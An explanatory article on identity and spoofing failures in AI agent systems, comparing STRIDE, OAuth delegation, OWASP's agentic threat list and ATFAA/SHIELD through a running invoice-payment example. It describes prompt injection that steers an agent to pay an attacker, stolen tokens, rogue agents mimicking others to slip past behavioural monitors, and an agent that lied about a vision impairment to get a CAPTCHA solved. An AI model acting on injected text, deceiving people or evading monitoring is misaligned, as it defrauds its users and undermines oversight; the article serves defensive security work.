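# Spoofing and identity failures in agentic AI systems, and how threat frameworks classify them

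## Identity, spoofing and trust boundaries in systems of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to plan and take actions through tools, often for a person. Spoofing means presenting a false identity so that a system or person accepts it as genuine. Agents create many opportunities for spoofing because they take instructions, read material written by strangers, pass work to other agents, log in to services and visit websites, and in each case one side has to establish who the other is. Security specialists catalogue such failures in threat frameworks, and several organisations have now written frameworks specifically for agents.

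Definitions of an agent differ in emphasis. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that agents decide and act autonomously, "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, names planning, memory and the use of tools. Tools matter most for identity because an agent that mistakes a stranger for its user may use them to send the stranger money, whereas a chatbot would just give the stranger an answer.

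Consider an office assistant agent that works for an employee, Dana, and reads her mail. An invoice arrives from a supplier. The assistant opens the supplier's website to check the details and asks the company's finance agent to prepare a payment. The finance agent matches the invoice to a purchase order and fills in the payment form. The assistant shows the result to Dana. After she approves it, the assistant calls the bank's payment service, which moves the money.

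### Principals and their credentials

Dana, the two agents and the bank's service are all principals, meaning parties that can hold an identity and receive permissions. The security specialist Crispin Cowan, quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, has a stricter definition: any active part of a system whose access privileges differ from those of some other component it talks to. By that definition, the assistant and the finance agent are separate principals even if the company runs both on the same model, because the assistant can open Dana's mailbox and the finance agent cannot.

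Authentication is checking that a party is who it claims to be. Authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do. The bank authenticates when it confirms that the caller is Dana's assistant, and it authorizes when it decides that this assistant may pay known suppliers up to, say, 5,000 euros. Either check can fail while the other works. For example, authorization fails if the bank identifies the assistant correctly but lets it pay anyone any sum. Booth and colleagues put identification before both checks, since an agent first needs an identity of its own so that access systems can tell it from a human.

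The assistant normally presents an access token instead of a password. An access token is a digital pass that lets its holder use a service within stated limits and for a stated time. OAuth is the common standard for issuing these tokens. Many are "bearer" tokens, which the holder can present without further proof of eligibility (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*). This makes them convenient but also worth stealing. A short lifetime limits the damage, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* gives a worked example in which the token is valid for one minute.

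A non-human identity is an account, key or credential that belongs to software rather than a person. OWASP warns that such identities may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session. Dana logs out when she finishes work, so a login in her name at three in the morning looks odd. The finance agent's account may be active at all hours, so an intruder using it at that time would not look unusual.

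Two open standards can carry the traffic in the example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, here the bank's service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's development kits at more than 400 million. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find and message one another. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes itself, its skills and its address, and the assistant reads the finance agent's card to learn where to send its request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026 and added signed cards, which let a reader check an agent's identity cryptographically. Before that, the specification defined an agent card only as the agent's description of itself.

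### Threat models and STRIDE

A threat model is a structured account of what a system does, what can go wrong and what to do about it. OWASP adds a fourth question from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: did we do a good enough job? The best-known aid for working out what can go wrong is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed to their colleagues at Microsoft in *The threats to our products*. The paper appeared in an internal journal and, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog's *20 Years of STRIDE*, did not become public for over a decade.

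The letters stand for six classes of threat, and Dana's invoice can suffer all of them:

- Spoofing: a fraudster writes to the assistant in the supplier's name.
- Tampering: somebody alters the account number between the finance agent and the bank.
- Repudiation: after a disputed payment, no record proves who approved it, so whoever did can deny it.
- Information disclosure: the assistant forwards a confidential contract to an outsider.
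- Denial of service: a flood of requests stalls the finance agent.
- Elevation of privilege: the assistant acquires the right to approve its own payments.

These classes overlap. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, the scheme is "not a rigorous classification mechanism", since a successful elevation of privilege can lead straight to tampering. Of the six classes, spoofing overlaps most with the others. Kohnfelder and Garg list it under its own heading, then mention it again under repudiation, as a way to hide who acted, and under information disclosure and elevation of privilege, as a way to gain unauthorized access. Practitioners tolerate the overlap because each class has standard remedies, so even a rough label helps them find a fix, though a wrong label would lead them to the wrong one.

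Engineers use STRIDE to decide which threats to look for and trust boundaries to decide where to look. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes how the company's teams used the two together. They drew a diagram of the system, with boxes for people and outside systems, circles for code, arrows for data flows and parallel lines for stored data. They added dotted lines between parts that operated at different privilege levels. Then they checked each element for the STRIDE threats known from experience to affect that type of element. The Shostack + Friends Blog traces the dotted lines to the 2003 edition of a Microsoft security manual, whose 2002 edition had none.

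Trust boundaries are worth examining because, according to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls that cross them often need authentication and authorization, and the receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted. Inside a boundary, lying about identity gains little because both parties can already do the same things. The word "trust" has confused enough learners that Shostack now writes simply of "boundaries", since the idea requires only a difference in rights.

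OWASP considers STRIDE too closely tied to conventional software to be used for AI without extension. One difficulty is that an agent's trust boundaries are hard to draw. Dana's instructions and the text of a stranger's email reach the assistant's language model as a single input, with no trust boundary between them.

### Five exchanges where identity matters

| Exchange | In the example | What has to be true |
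|---|---|---|
| Person to agent | Dana tells the assistant to pay the invoice | The order comes from Dana |
| Agent to person | The assistant asks Dana to approve the payment | The request comes from her assistant and shows the real payee |
| Agent to agent | The assistant asks the finance agent to prepare the payment | Both are the company's own agents |
| Agent to tool | The assistant calls the bank's service | The bank knows who is calling and for whom; the service is the real bank |
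| Agent to website | The assistant opens the supplier's site | The site is the supplier's; the site can tell what sort of visitor it has |

Mistakes in one exchange contribute to mistakes in the next. Shostack made this point about phishing, which he attributed to poor authentication of emails, websites and users, three layers that together produced "tremendous fraud". In the example, a forged email can carry a link to a forged supplier site. The assistant compares the account number in the forged email with the one on the forged site, and they match.

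### Four ways an identity can fail

People often use "spoofing" for four failures that need different remedies. The division below is meant to help readers tell them apart and is not an official scheme.

A forged identity is one that an attacker claims without holding its credentials. For example, an attacker might write to an AI assistant under a supplier's name and announce a new bank account. Better authentication is the right defense here because it can detect the false claim.

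An attacker who steals a genuine identity presents no false credential to detect. If the attacker copies the assistant's access token from a log file and presents it to the bank, the bank's check succeeds, as it should. Zitadel's *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, a post by a vendor of identity software, calls this "a theft problem before it's an identity problem". The useful defences are tokens that expire quickly and tokens that work only with a secret key the thief does not have. Kohnfelder and Garg put theft and forgery under one heading in 1999, listing forged email alongside intercepted passwords, and OWASP also groups the two in its threat T9.

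An identity failure is harder to recognize when the agent's identity is genuine but someone else is steering it. The supplier's email contains hidden text that tells the assistant to pay a different account, and the assistant does so under its own name and with its own valid token. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate powers tricks it into using them.

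*The Confused Deputy* gave the problem its name. In it, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. The operating system had correctly identified the program making the request. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, with no way to indicate which it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have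 needed to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

For agents, the usual route to the same result is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text placed in its input as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, since the candidate never interacts with the system itself. SQL injection, an older attack, inserts commands into a database through a form field, and programmers can prevent it with queries that keep data and commands apart. David C argues that language models allow no such separation, because everything in the input is text from which the model predicts the next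 piece of text. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but on this view a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and its builders can only limit the harm that results when it is confused.

David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule would have saved Dana's money, since an outside supplier has no right to make payments from her company's account. But it would also restrict the assistant's main job, which is paying invoices that arrive by email. The assistant could draft a payment after reading the email, but a person or a fixed program would have to release it.

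Under STRIDE, this is arguably elevation of privilege rather than spoofing. Kohnfelder and Garg use that category for a server that carries out privileged operations for an unauthorized user, which is the same problem Hardy described. Stronger authentication of the assistant would not prevent it.

The last failure is a concealed identity. The assistant visits the supplier's website and presents itself as a person using an ordinary browser. It may be doing nothing harmful, and it is not posing as anyone in particular, but the site cannot apply any rules it has for automated visitors or trace the visit to the agent or to Dana. Kohnfelder and Garg list concealment as a use of spoofing, under repudiation.

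### Impersonation and delegation

Impersonation ordinarily means something an attacker does, but OAuth standards also use the word for a permitted arrangement. Readers who miss this can misread much of the writing on agents. The distinction comes from RFC 8693 (Jones and colleagues, 2020), which describes how a program exchanges one token for another.

Suppose the assistant needs to call the bank for Dana. If the assistant impersonates her, it receives her rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context", where B is Dana. The bank's log then reads "Dana paid 4,200 euros". Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it is acting as her representative. The log then reads "the assistant, for Dana, paid 4,200 euros".

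In the exchange, the assistant sends an authorization server a token that represents Dana and, if it is requesting delegation, normally a second token that represents itself. The server validates them, applies its policy for the bank's service and issues a new token, which under delegation names both parties. But the second token is optional, and the server determines whether the new token names both parties, so a company can comply fully with RFC 8693 and still have logs that mention only Dana. Jones and colleagues also warn that if a server does not authenticate the program making the request, anyone who has stolen one token can use that server to obtain others.

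An authorization server can limit impersonation to a narrow set of rights, a short period or a single use. Kohnfelder and Garg treat a server's failure to impersonate its client as a vulnerability, because a server that borrows the client's identity can do only what the client may do, while one that acts under its own identity may do far more. Impersonation therefore helps defend against confused deputies, but it loses the record of who acted. Delegation keeps that record and can carry equally narrow rights, so it suits agents better. Neither approach stops prompt injection, because an assistant that follows hidden text in an email will still present a valid delegated token.

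Impersonation can also happen without an exchange or anyone deciding on it. Zitadel describes employees who paste a personal access token into an agent's settings because it is the quickest way to get the agent running. The agent can then reach whatever the employee's token can reach, and every log entry carries the employee's name. If Dana sets up her assistant this way and a payment goes to the wrong account, the bank's records cannot show whether Dana, the assistant, or someone who copied the token from the settings file made it.

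## How OWASP classifies identity spoofing by and against agents

Dana's company could use OWASP's *Agentic AI* to find out which identity failures threaten her assistant. Version 1.1, dated December 2025, lists seventeen threats (T1 to T17) with example attacks and countermeasures. OWASP wrote it for people who build and defend agents, and suggests that they also choose a full threat-modelling method. It recommends MAESTRO, which extends STRIDE to agents layer by layer. The guide itself doesn't follow such a method because OWASP thinks methods can deter newcomers.

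OWASP gives identity spoofing its own threat number, T9. But forged, stolen, steered and concealed identities also appear under many of the other numbers, and the number a team assigns to an incident determines which countermeasures the team reads about.

### Six questions and seventeen threats

OWASP arranges the threats by six yes-or-no questions about the system, which it calls a decision path.

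| Question | Threats to examine if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent work out for itself the steps to its goals? | T6 goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 repudiation and untraceability |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations |
| 3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 insecure inter-agent protocol abuse; T17 supply chain compromise |
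| 4. Does the system rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? | T9 identity spoofing and impersonation |
| 5. Does it need people in order to work? | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation |
| 6. Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 agent communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

A team that takes Question 4 literally would skip T9 for the kind of system that is easiest to fool. If agents accept any message that reaches them, the system does not rely on authentication, so the team would answer no. OWASP does not apply the question so strictly in its own worked examples. In one, a malicious agent in a smart home mimics a trusted security assistant, sends false "all clear" signals and blocks real alerts. OWASP files this under T9 and explains that the attack succeeds because trust between agents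 is often implicit. A safer question would be whether anything in the system depends on who a party is.

### The six scenarios of T9

OWASP defines T9 as attackers exploiting authentication mechanisms to impersonate agents or users and act "under false identities". A longer description also covers impersonating outside services. The table below lists OWASP's six scenarios, but the sorting in its two right-hand columns is not OWASP's.

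| OWASP's scenario | What the attacker does | Kind of failure | Valid credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User impersonation | Plants instructions in text that an email agent reads, so that it sends malicious mail in its user's name | Steered identity | Yes |
| Agent identity spoofing | Compromises an HR onboarding agent and uses its permissions to create fraudulent accounts | Steered or stolen identity | Yes |
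| Behavioural mimicry | Runs a rogue agent that copies a legitimate agent's style and decisions | Forged identity | No |
| Cross-platform identity spoofing | Runs an agent that changes its identity to suit each platform, and exploits rights that outside tools such as GitHub pass on too freely | Forged identity, plus excessive rights | Partly |
| Incriminating another user | Exploits weak authentication to act as another user, who then takes the blame | Forged or stolen identity | Depends on the way in |
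| Persistent agent identity takeover | Finds an agent's long-lived token in misconfigured cloud storage and uses it across a company's services | Stolen identity | Yes |

In at least three of the six scenarios, then, the credentials are valid and a perfect authentication check would let the attacker through. The HR agent in the scenario titled "Agent Identity Spoofing" is the company's own, so no agent is spoofed. The false identities are the accounts it creates. Once they exist, the company's systems will treat them as genuine too, so an invented employee can pass every later login check. OWASP does not say how the attacker compromised the agent, and the remedy depends on the method. Replacing a stolen token would shut out a thief but would do nothing about hidden instructions in a job applicant's file.

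OWASP counts the email scenario as impersonation because the attacker's actions are "directly attributed to the user's identity", as it explains in its threat model for an office copilot, an assistant much like Dana's. In the example there, a prompt injection makes the copilot corrupt customer records while it acts as the user. On this reasoning, almost any prompt injection against an agent that acts in somebody's name is also a case of T9, and usually of several other threats. OWASP lists eleven threats to the copilot, and its examples for eight of them begin with an indirect prompt injection. The threat numbers mostly describe what an attacker achieves, so they are a poor guide to how the attacker got in.

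Version 1.1 extends T9 from false claims to the takeover of what OWASP calls a formal, persistent agent identity, meaning an account that an agent keeps from one task to the next, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. The threat's title includes "Agent Identity Compromise" as an alternative name, and OWASP illustrates it with the scenario of the token in cloud storage. According to OWASP, such an identity gives a thief long-term access that "bypasses the agent's conversational interface and its guardrails". The thief calls the company's services directly, so the requests don't pass through the language model and its training to refuse harmful ones can't stop them. The access lasts until somebody revokes or replaces the credential, and the theft may go unnoticed because other systems trust the agent.

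### Threats that border on T9

T3, privilege compromise, is the threat most similar to T9. The difference is roughly that authentication fails in T9 and authorization fails in T3. In one of OWASP's T3 examples, an HR agent can reach the finance system because nobody limited the scope of its access. In another, "Shadow Agent Deployment", an attacker creates a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials. This example could just as well be T9, because services accept the rogue agent under somebody else's identity. The overlap matters little here because OWASP covers both threats in the same set of countermeasures.

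It could do more harm with T8, repudiation and untraceability. OWASP's T8 scenarios concern missing or incomplete records, as when an attacker manipulates a financial system's logs so that unauthorized transactions leave no trace. OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter. But when an attacker incriminates another user, the record is complete and names the wrong person, so a signed log would preserve the false name. To clear Dana, her company would need the log to show which credential the caller used, from which machine and through which agent.

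Among agents that work together, OWASP spreads impersonation over four more threats:

- T12 concerns messages between agents. An attacker forges messages that make it look as if the other agents agree.
- T13 concerns rogue agents. One of them impersonates a financial approval agent and injects fraudulent transactions.
- T14 concerns people who exploit the way agents rely on each other. An attacker compromises the agents that check identities and makes one of them vouch falsely for another.
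- T16 concerns flaws in protocols such as MCP and A2A, including weak links between a message and the identity of its sender.

The fake approval agent in T13 also fully meets the definition of T9. OWASP's threat model for an expense-claims system includes a compromised HR agent that uses the payroll system's permissions to grant fraudulent salary increases. OWASP files this attack under T13, although it is almost the same as the T9 example of an HR agent that creates fraudulent accounts. The expense-claims model lists nine threats but not T9, even though one employee might well submit a claim in another's name.

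A team that chose T13 would find OWASP's measures for multi-agent systems, such as message authentication and the isolation of rogue agents. Under T9, it would find short-lived credentials and approval for account changes. The payroll fraud calls for both sets of measures, so it seems wise to look up every threat number that fits rather than choosing only one.

In the entry for T13, OWASP also writes that "cryptographic attestation mechanisms for LLMs do not yet exist", a limitation that affects all agent authentication. Attestation is signed evidence of what software is running, and where. A company can check that a message carries the finance agent's signature, but by OWASP's account it cannot get comparable proof that the message came from the expected, unaltered language model. It has to rely instead on controlled hosting, regular test attacks and monitoring.

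Dana's invoice falls under T15, human manipulation, if she sends the money herself. In OWASP's example, a prompt injection makes a business copilot replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the user trusts the answer and makes the transfer. Only the payee's identity is false. OWASP's measures for T15 include restricting the agent's tools, limiting its ability to display links and filtering its answers with another model. They do not include comparing the account number with one the company already has on file, which is the simplest safeguard against this fraud.

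### The agent that claimed a vision impairment

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle websites use to tell people from programs. OWASP recounts that an agent hired a person to solve one and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. It presents this as a real-world case of deception by an agent and classifies it under T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviours.

By OWASP's definitions that is the right place. T9 is about attackers who exploit authentication, and this story has no attacker and no login. OWASP's summary of T7 describes agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". (It does not keep to this strictly, since its T7 example for the office copilot has an attacker instructing the agent to steal data behind a normal-looking summary.)

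Spoofing in the wider sense did occur, against both the worker and the website. The worker believed the client was a person with poor eyesight. The website received a correct solution and classified its visitor as human. The second deception concealed the visitor's identity, which is the one kind of failure that none of the six T9 scenarios includes.

The classification therefore reflects the position of the company that runs the agent, for which an outsider posing as the agent is a security problem and the agent posing as somebody else is a behaviour problem. The worker and the website would not see much difference. For T7, OWASP proposes training models to refuse harmful tasks, asking a person to confirm high-risk actions, and looking for inconsistencies between an agent's output and its expected reasoning. Confirmation would probably have failed here, because few companies would class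 a small payment for a small task as high-risk. Checking the reasoning would have had a better chance if the agent had written down its plan to lie and another system had compared the plan with the message.

None of these measures protects the worker or the website. Stronger identities for agents would not have helped them either, because neither asked for proof of identity and an agent passing as a person would not volunteer it. A company that looks for spoofing only under T9 will consider who might impersonate its agent, but may overlook impersonation by the agent itself.

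### Playbook 4

OWASP groups its countermeasures into six playbooks, each with proactive, reactive and detective steps. Playbook 4 covers authentication, identity and privileges, and lists T3 and T9 as its targets. OWASP's overview table also assigns T16 to Playbooks 3 and 4, but neither playbook lists T16 as a target, so readers need the table to find the measures against protocol abuse.

OWASP's proactive steps begin with cryptographic identity verification, in which an agent proves that it holds a secret key without revealing it. Agents should verify each other, have only the permissions their role requires, and pass privileges to other agents only within predefined workflows. Their credentials should expire after a short time. OWASP also asks for repeated authentication during long sessions and multi-factor authentication on high-privilege AI accounts.

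Under the reactive heading, OWASP recommends automatically expiring elevated permissions, flagging agents that receive roles outside their usual work, and requiring a second agent or a person to approve high-risk actions that change authentication. Most of these measures still have to be in place before an attack.

The detection steps mostly involve comparing an agent's current behavior with its past behavior. The company watches for unexpected role changes, privileged actions outside the agent's normal scope, logins that don't fit earlier patterns, and repeated failed logins. It also looks for chains of tool calls that trigger one another across agents, and isolates agents that produce suspicious traffic.

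In OWASP's own scenarios, short-lived credentials would deal well with the token in cloud storage, which would probably have expired before anyone found it. Requiring consent for authentication changes would suit the HR agent, provided the reviewer checks each new account against a list of people the company has hired. If the reviewer is a second agent that reads the same poisoned file, it may make the same mistake. Cryptographic verification would stop the mimic because it has no key.

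The email agent is harder to protect because it holds the right key, its job requires permission to send mail, and the consent rule in Playbook 4 covers only changes to authentication. OWASP's Playbook 3 recommends explicit user approval for tools with financial, medical or administrative functions, but ordinary email would often fall outside those categories. Dana's company would have to add its own rule, such as allowing the assistant to draft mail to strangers but not send it.

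### Multi-factor authentication for an AI account

Multi-factor authentication requires two or more different kinds of evidence, such as a password that a person knows and a phone that they carry. It works because a thief who obtains one rarely obtains the other. OWASP does not explain what an agent's second factor would be. An agent has no phone or fingerprint. It could hold a second secret, but if both secrets are stored on the same server, whoever copies one can probably copy the other.

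A second factor also protects only the login, and an attacker with a stolen token doesn't need to log in. *OWASP ASI03*, an analysis by the security vendor Adversa AI, argues that with agents in general there is "no one to re-authenticate", because they act through bearer credentials. In the cloud storage scenario, multi-factor authentication on the agent's account would therefore not have helped. Repeated authentication would have helped only if it required something besides the token.

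A closer equivalent is a token that works only with a key that stays on the agent's machine. Google Cloud offers this for its agents. To prevent token theft, it cryptographically binds each agent's access tokens to the agent's certificate, a digital document that ties an identity to a key. This would have stopped the thief in the cloud storage scenario. It does not protect against an attacker who controls the machine, or against prompt injection, which does not require stealing anything.

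Conventional multi-factor authentication is still useful for the employees who administer the agent's account. They can create new tokens and widen the agent's permissions, and unlike the agent, they have phones to authenticate with. Multi-factor authentication can also protect the approval of a large payment if the bank asks Dana to confirm the payee and amount on her own device, through a channel the assistant cannot access.

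### Behavioural profiling against a mimic

For T9, OWASP recommends a second model that learns how an agent normally behaves and reports deviations. The same entry describes a rogue agent that gains access by imitating a legitimate agent's interaction style and decisions, which removes the deviations the second model is meant to detect.

Writing style is a particularly weak sign of identity among AI agents. Two agents that run on the same commercial language model tend to write alike, and an attacker can use that model too. Actions are harder to fake for long, because the impostor eventually has to do something that benefits the attacker. A false finance agent can copy the real one's tone, but it has to pay an account that the real one has never paid. A profile of payees, amounts and opened files is more likely to expose an impostor than a profile of language. It still fails when the harmful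 act looks like routine work. For example, an HR agent creates accounts every day, and OWASP's scenario has the attacker "masquerading as normal system behavior".

False alarms also limit monitoring. If the finance agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 500, staff receive 20 false alarms a day. If an impostor commits one fraud a month, staff must examine about 600 false alarms for every real one, even if the monitor catches every fraud. Reviewers tend to tire and approve actions they should have stopped, a threat OWASP classifies as T10.

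An attacker may also be able to change what counts as normal. In OWASP's expense-claims example, an attacker repeatedly submits slightly altered fraudulent transactions, which the agent flags at first but later accepts as ordinary. A profile that updates itself could drift in the same way. Legitimate changes can also cause false alarms. If a company moves its finance agent to a newer model, the monitor may flag the agent as an impostor.

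OWASP gives no figures on how often profiling catches a mimic. There are strong reasons to expect it to catch few when other systems recognise an agent only by its behaviour. If those systems check the agent's key first, they keep the mimic out, and profiling can be used for what it does better, which is detecting when an agent with valid credentials starts behaving unusually.

### ASI03, ASI07 and ASI09 in the Top 10

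In the same month as version 1.1, OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list for readers who want priorities. OWASP (2025) describes it as the work of more than 100 experts and a starting point for reducing risks. Its entries, ASI01 to ASI10, are named after the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group behind both documents. The edition has 2026 in its title but dates from December 9, 2025, and it was still the one on OWASP's page at the start of December 2026. OWASP dates a new edition of its separate Top 10 for language model applications to August 2026, so the threats guide's references to that list use the older 2025 numbering.

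OWASP covers identity failures in agents mainly under three entries: ASI03, identity and privilege abuse; ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication; and ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced the list as a response to incidents and said the risks were "not theoretical". Their post names a real product or incident for six of the ten entries, but for none of the three identity entries. The identity risks may still be real, but the post gives less evidence for them than its tone suggests.

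In his *Agentic Security* slides, Sotiropoulos (2026) briefly defines each risk and gives an example. The slides still mark the list as a release candidate. ASI03 covers weak permission limits and loose delegation, which let one agent gain another's powers through stored credentials or inherited roles. In the example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a site that stores software projects, and leaks it to an agent with fewer rights while handing over a task. An attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private project public or delete it. Sotiropoulos calls this a confused deputy. He recommends tokens bound to one workflow, which would have stopped the attack if GitHub, or a gateway in front of it, refused the token outside the original task.

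ASI03 thus combines T3 and most of T9 in one entry, as Playbook 4 does. Vendors' summaries trace the problem to identity systems designed for people. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes an "attribution gap" when agents have no identity of their own. Descope adds that nothing distinguishes what the user authorized from what the agent decided by itself.

LatticeFlow AI lists five patterns under the heading, which covers more than forged identities. One pattern is the injection of a synthetic identity, which is forgery. Another is a permission that goes out of date between the check and the action, which can happen without anyone lying about who they are. For example, an assistant checks at nine that Dana can approve payments, Dana loses that right at noon, and the assistant pays an invoice at three based on the earlier check.

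Attacks that hide instructions in an email mostly move from the identity entries to ASI01, agent goal hijack. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI01 with EchoLeak, an exploit in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data using the victim's own permissions. This seems a better category than T9 because it focuses on the text the agent read rather than on a login that worked as intended. Adversa AI reports an argument that the identity entry, ASI03, deserves a higher rank because a hijacked agent can do only what its identity permits. That is a good reason to restrict permissions, but it does not make hijacking an authentication failure.

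ASI07 covers the forged messages and false agents of T12, T13 and T16, along with the mimic from T9. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents accept it and send it their instructions. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* recommends mutual authentication, signed messages, single-use numbers to expose repeated messages, and registries that hold signed agent cards. A signature would reveal a copied card if the attacker had changed its address, but not a new card signed with the attacker's own key, unless the recipient knew which key to expect. Registries are supposed to provide that information, and Sotiropoulos rates them as having strong support in standards but "weak implementations".

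The CAPTCHA agent fits none of the three. ASI09 covers people who trust an agent too much, but the worker did not know there was an agent. The nearest entry is ASI10, rogue agents, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". OWASP again treats an agent that hides what it is as a problem with its behavior.

ASI09 corresponds to T15. Sotiropoulos describes a copilot that declares a supplier payment safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A false entry in its memory influenced the verification, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* notes that the human performs "the final, audited action", which hides the agent's part in it. The bank's log will correctly show that the operator approved the payment, but to find out why, an investigator would need a record of what the copilot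 told the operator and what it had read beforehand.

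## How ATFAA and MAESTRO place identity failures among trust boundaries

OWASP mostly sorts threats by what an attacker achieves, while two other frameworks from early 2025 sort them by where they arise in the system. ATFAA, the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents, groups threats by the part of an agent's work that they exploit and gives trust boundaries their own group. MAESTRO groups them by layers of technology, from the language model at the bottom to interactions between agents at the top. Location matters because a company can often stop an identity failure before the point where it does damage. For example, a thief who uses the assistant's stolen token at the bank got it from the company's own server, where the company could have protected it.

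### ATFAA's five domains

Narajala and Narayan introduced ATFAA in *Securing Agentic AI* in April 2025, along with SHIELD, a set of six defensive strategies. Both work in security at Amazon Web Services but state that the research is unrelated to their jobs there. They argue that most existing frameworks treat an agent as an ordinary application with a language model inside, and so don't account for what happens when autonomy, long-term memory and tools combine. ATFAA groups nine threats into five domains and gives each threat a STRIDE label so that security teams can fit it into their existing work.

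| Domain | Threats | STRIDE class |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture vulnerabilities | T1 reasoning path hijacking; T2 corruption or drift of the agent's goals | Tampering |
| Temporal persistence threats | T3 poisoned knowledge and memory | Tampering; information disclosure |
| Operational execution vulnerabilities | T4 unauthorized action execution; T5 manipulation of computing resources | Elevation of privilege (T4); denial of service (T5) |
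| Trust boundary violations | T6 identity spoofing and trust exploitation; T7 human-agent trust manipulation | Spoofing |
| Governance circumvention | T8 oversight saturation; T9 governance evasion and obfuscation | Denial of service (T8); repudiation (T9) |

ATFAA's threat numbers look like OWASP's but mean different things. ATFAA's T6 is close to OWASP's T9, and its T7 is close to OWASP's T15. ATFAA's own T9 covers attackers who hide their tracks, for instance by using short-lived identities or dividing an attack among several agents. An incident report labeled only "T9" is therefore ambiguous in a company that uses both frameworks.

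### Trust boundary violations: T6 and T7

T6 covers attackers who exploit weakly separated or weakly checked identities to act under false authority or spread malicious instructions among agents. Narajala and Narayan describe two routes and coin a name for each.

"Identity inheritance" means that an agent takes on a user's permissions when it should not. Suppose Dana has access to the payroll system and uses an assistant to pay invoices. If the assistant receives all her permissions when she logs in, it can open payroll too, although it doesn't need to for its task. Anyone who gains influence over the assistant can then reach payroll, and the payroll log will show Dana as the user. OAuth impersonation works this way when nobody has narrowed the permissions that the agent receives.

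Agents use "trust attestation channels" to prove to one another who they are. These channels include secret keys, authentication tokens and the protocols that carry them. An attacker who steals a key, alters a token or exploits a flaw in the protocol can pass as a trusted agent. For example, an attacker with a copy of the finance agent's key could send messages that Dana's assistant would accept as coming from the finance agent. Narajala and Narayan use "attestation" loosely here, since a key does not show what software is running.

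T6 thus combines forged identities, stolen identities and overly broad permissions. An assistant that obeys hidden text in an email falls mostly under T1, which includes misleading material that an attacker places in an agent's input. The example given for T1 is a document-processing agent that approves transactions that break compliance rules and gives plausible reasons for doing so, which closely resembles the case of Dana's invoice. The payment that follows fits T4. Under ATFAA, the attack would therefore count as tampering and elevation of privilege in STRIDE terms, not spoofing.

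T7 covers attackers who exploit a person's trust in an agent. The agent's manipulated answers may sound falsely certain, cite a false authority, imitate a trusted writing style or urge immediate action. If the assistant tells Dana that the supplier's new account is genuine and that the payment is due within the hour, she may send the money herself without any technical control failing.

The label "Spoofing" only partly fits T7. An invented authority is a false identity, but an assistant that feigns certainty is still the real assistant, giving false advice. Authentication, the standard remedy for spoofing, would only confirm to Dana that the bad advice came from her own assistant.

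### SHIELD's controls for T6 and T7

Narajala and Narayan assign three of SHIELD's six strategies to T6:

- Segmentation isolates each agent, with the tools and data it needs, so that a false identity opens fewer doors. They assign it to the part of T6 that concerns agents and people.
- Escalation control checks identity and circumstances again before each sensitive operation, and grants extra rights only for as long as a task requires them.
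- Integrity verification compares the agent's code, model and memory with known digital fingerprints or signatures, and uses attestation to check the machine. They assign it to trust between agents.

The first two would work well against inherited payroll access, because the assistant would have no route to payroll while it was paying an invoice. Escalation control would also stop a thief with a stolen key if the repeated check required something besides that key. Integrity verification is less convincing, because a thief who copies the finance agent's key leaves the agent's code untouched, so the fingerprints still match. It would help only if each message had to include fresh evidence that it came from the genuine machine.

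SHIELD also has tamper-resistant logs, which are supposed to record identity and attribution. Narajala and Narayan assign them only to T9, but they would also be useful for T6, since identity inheritance puts the wrong name in the record.

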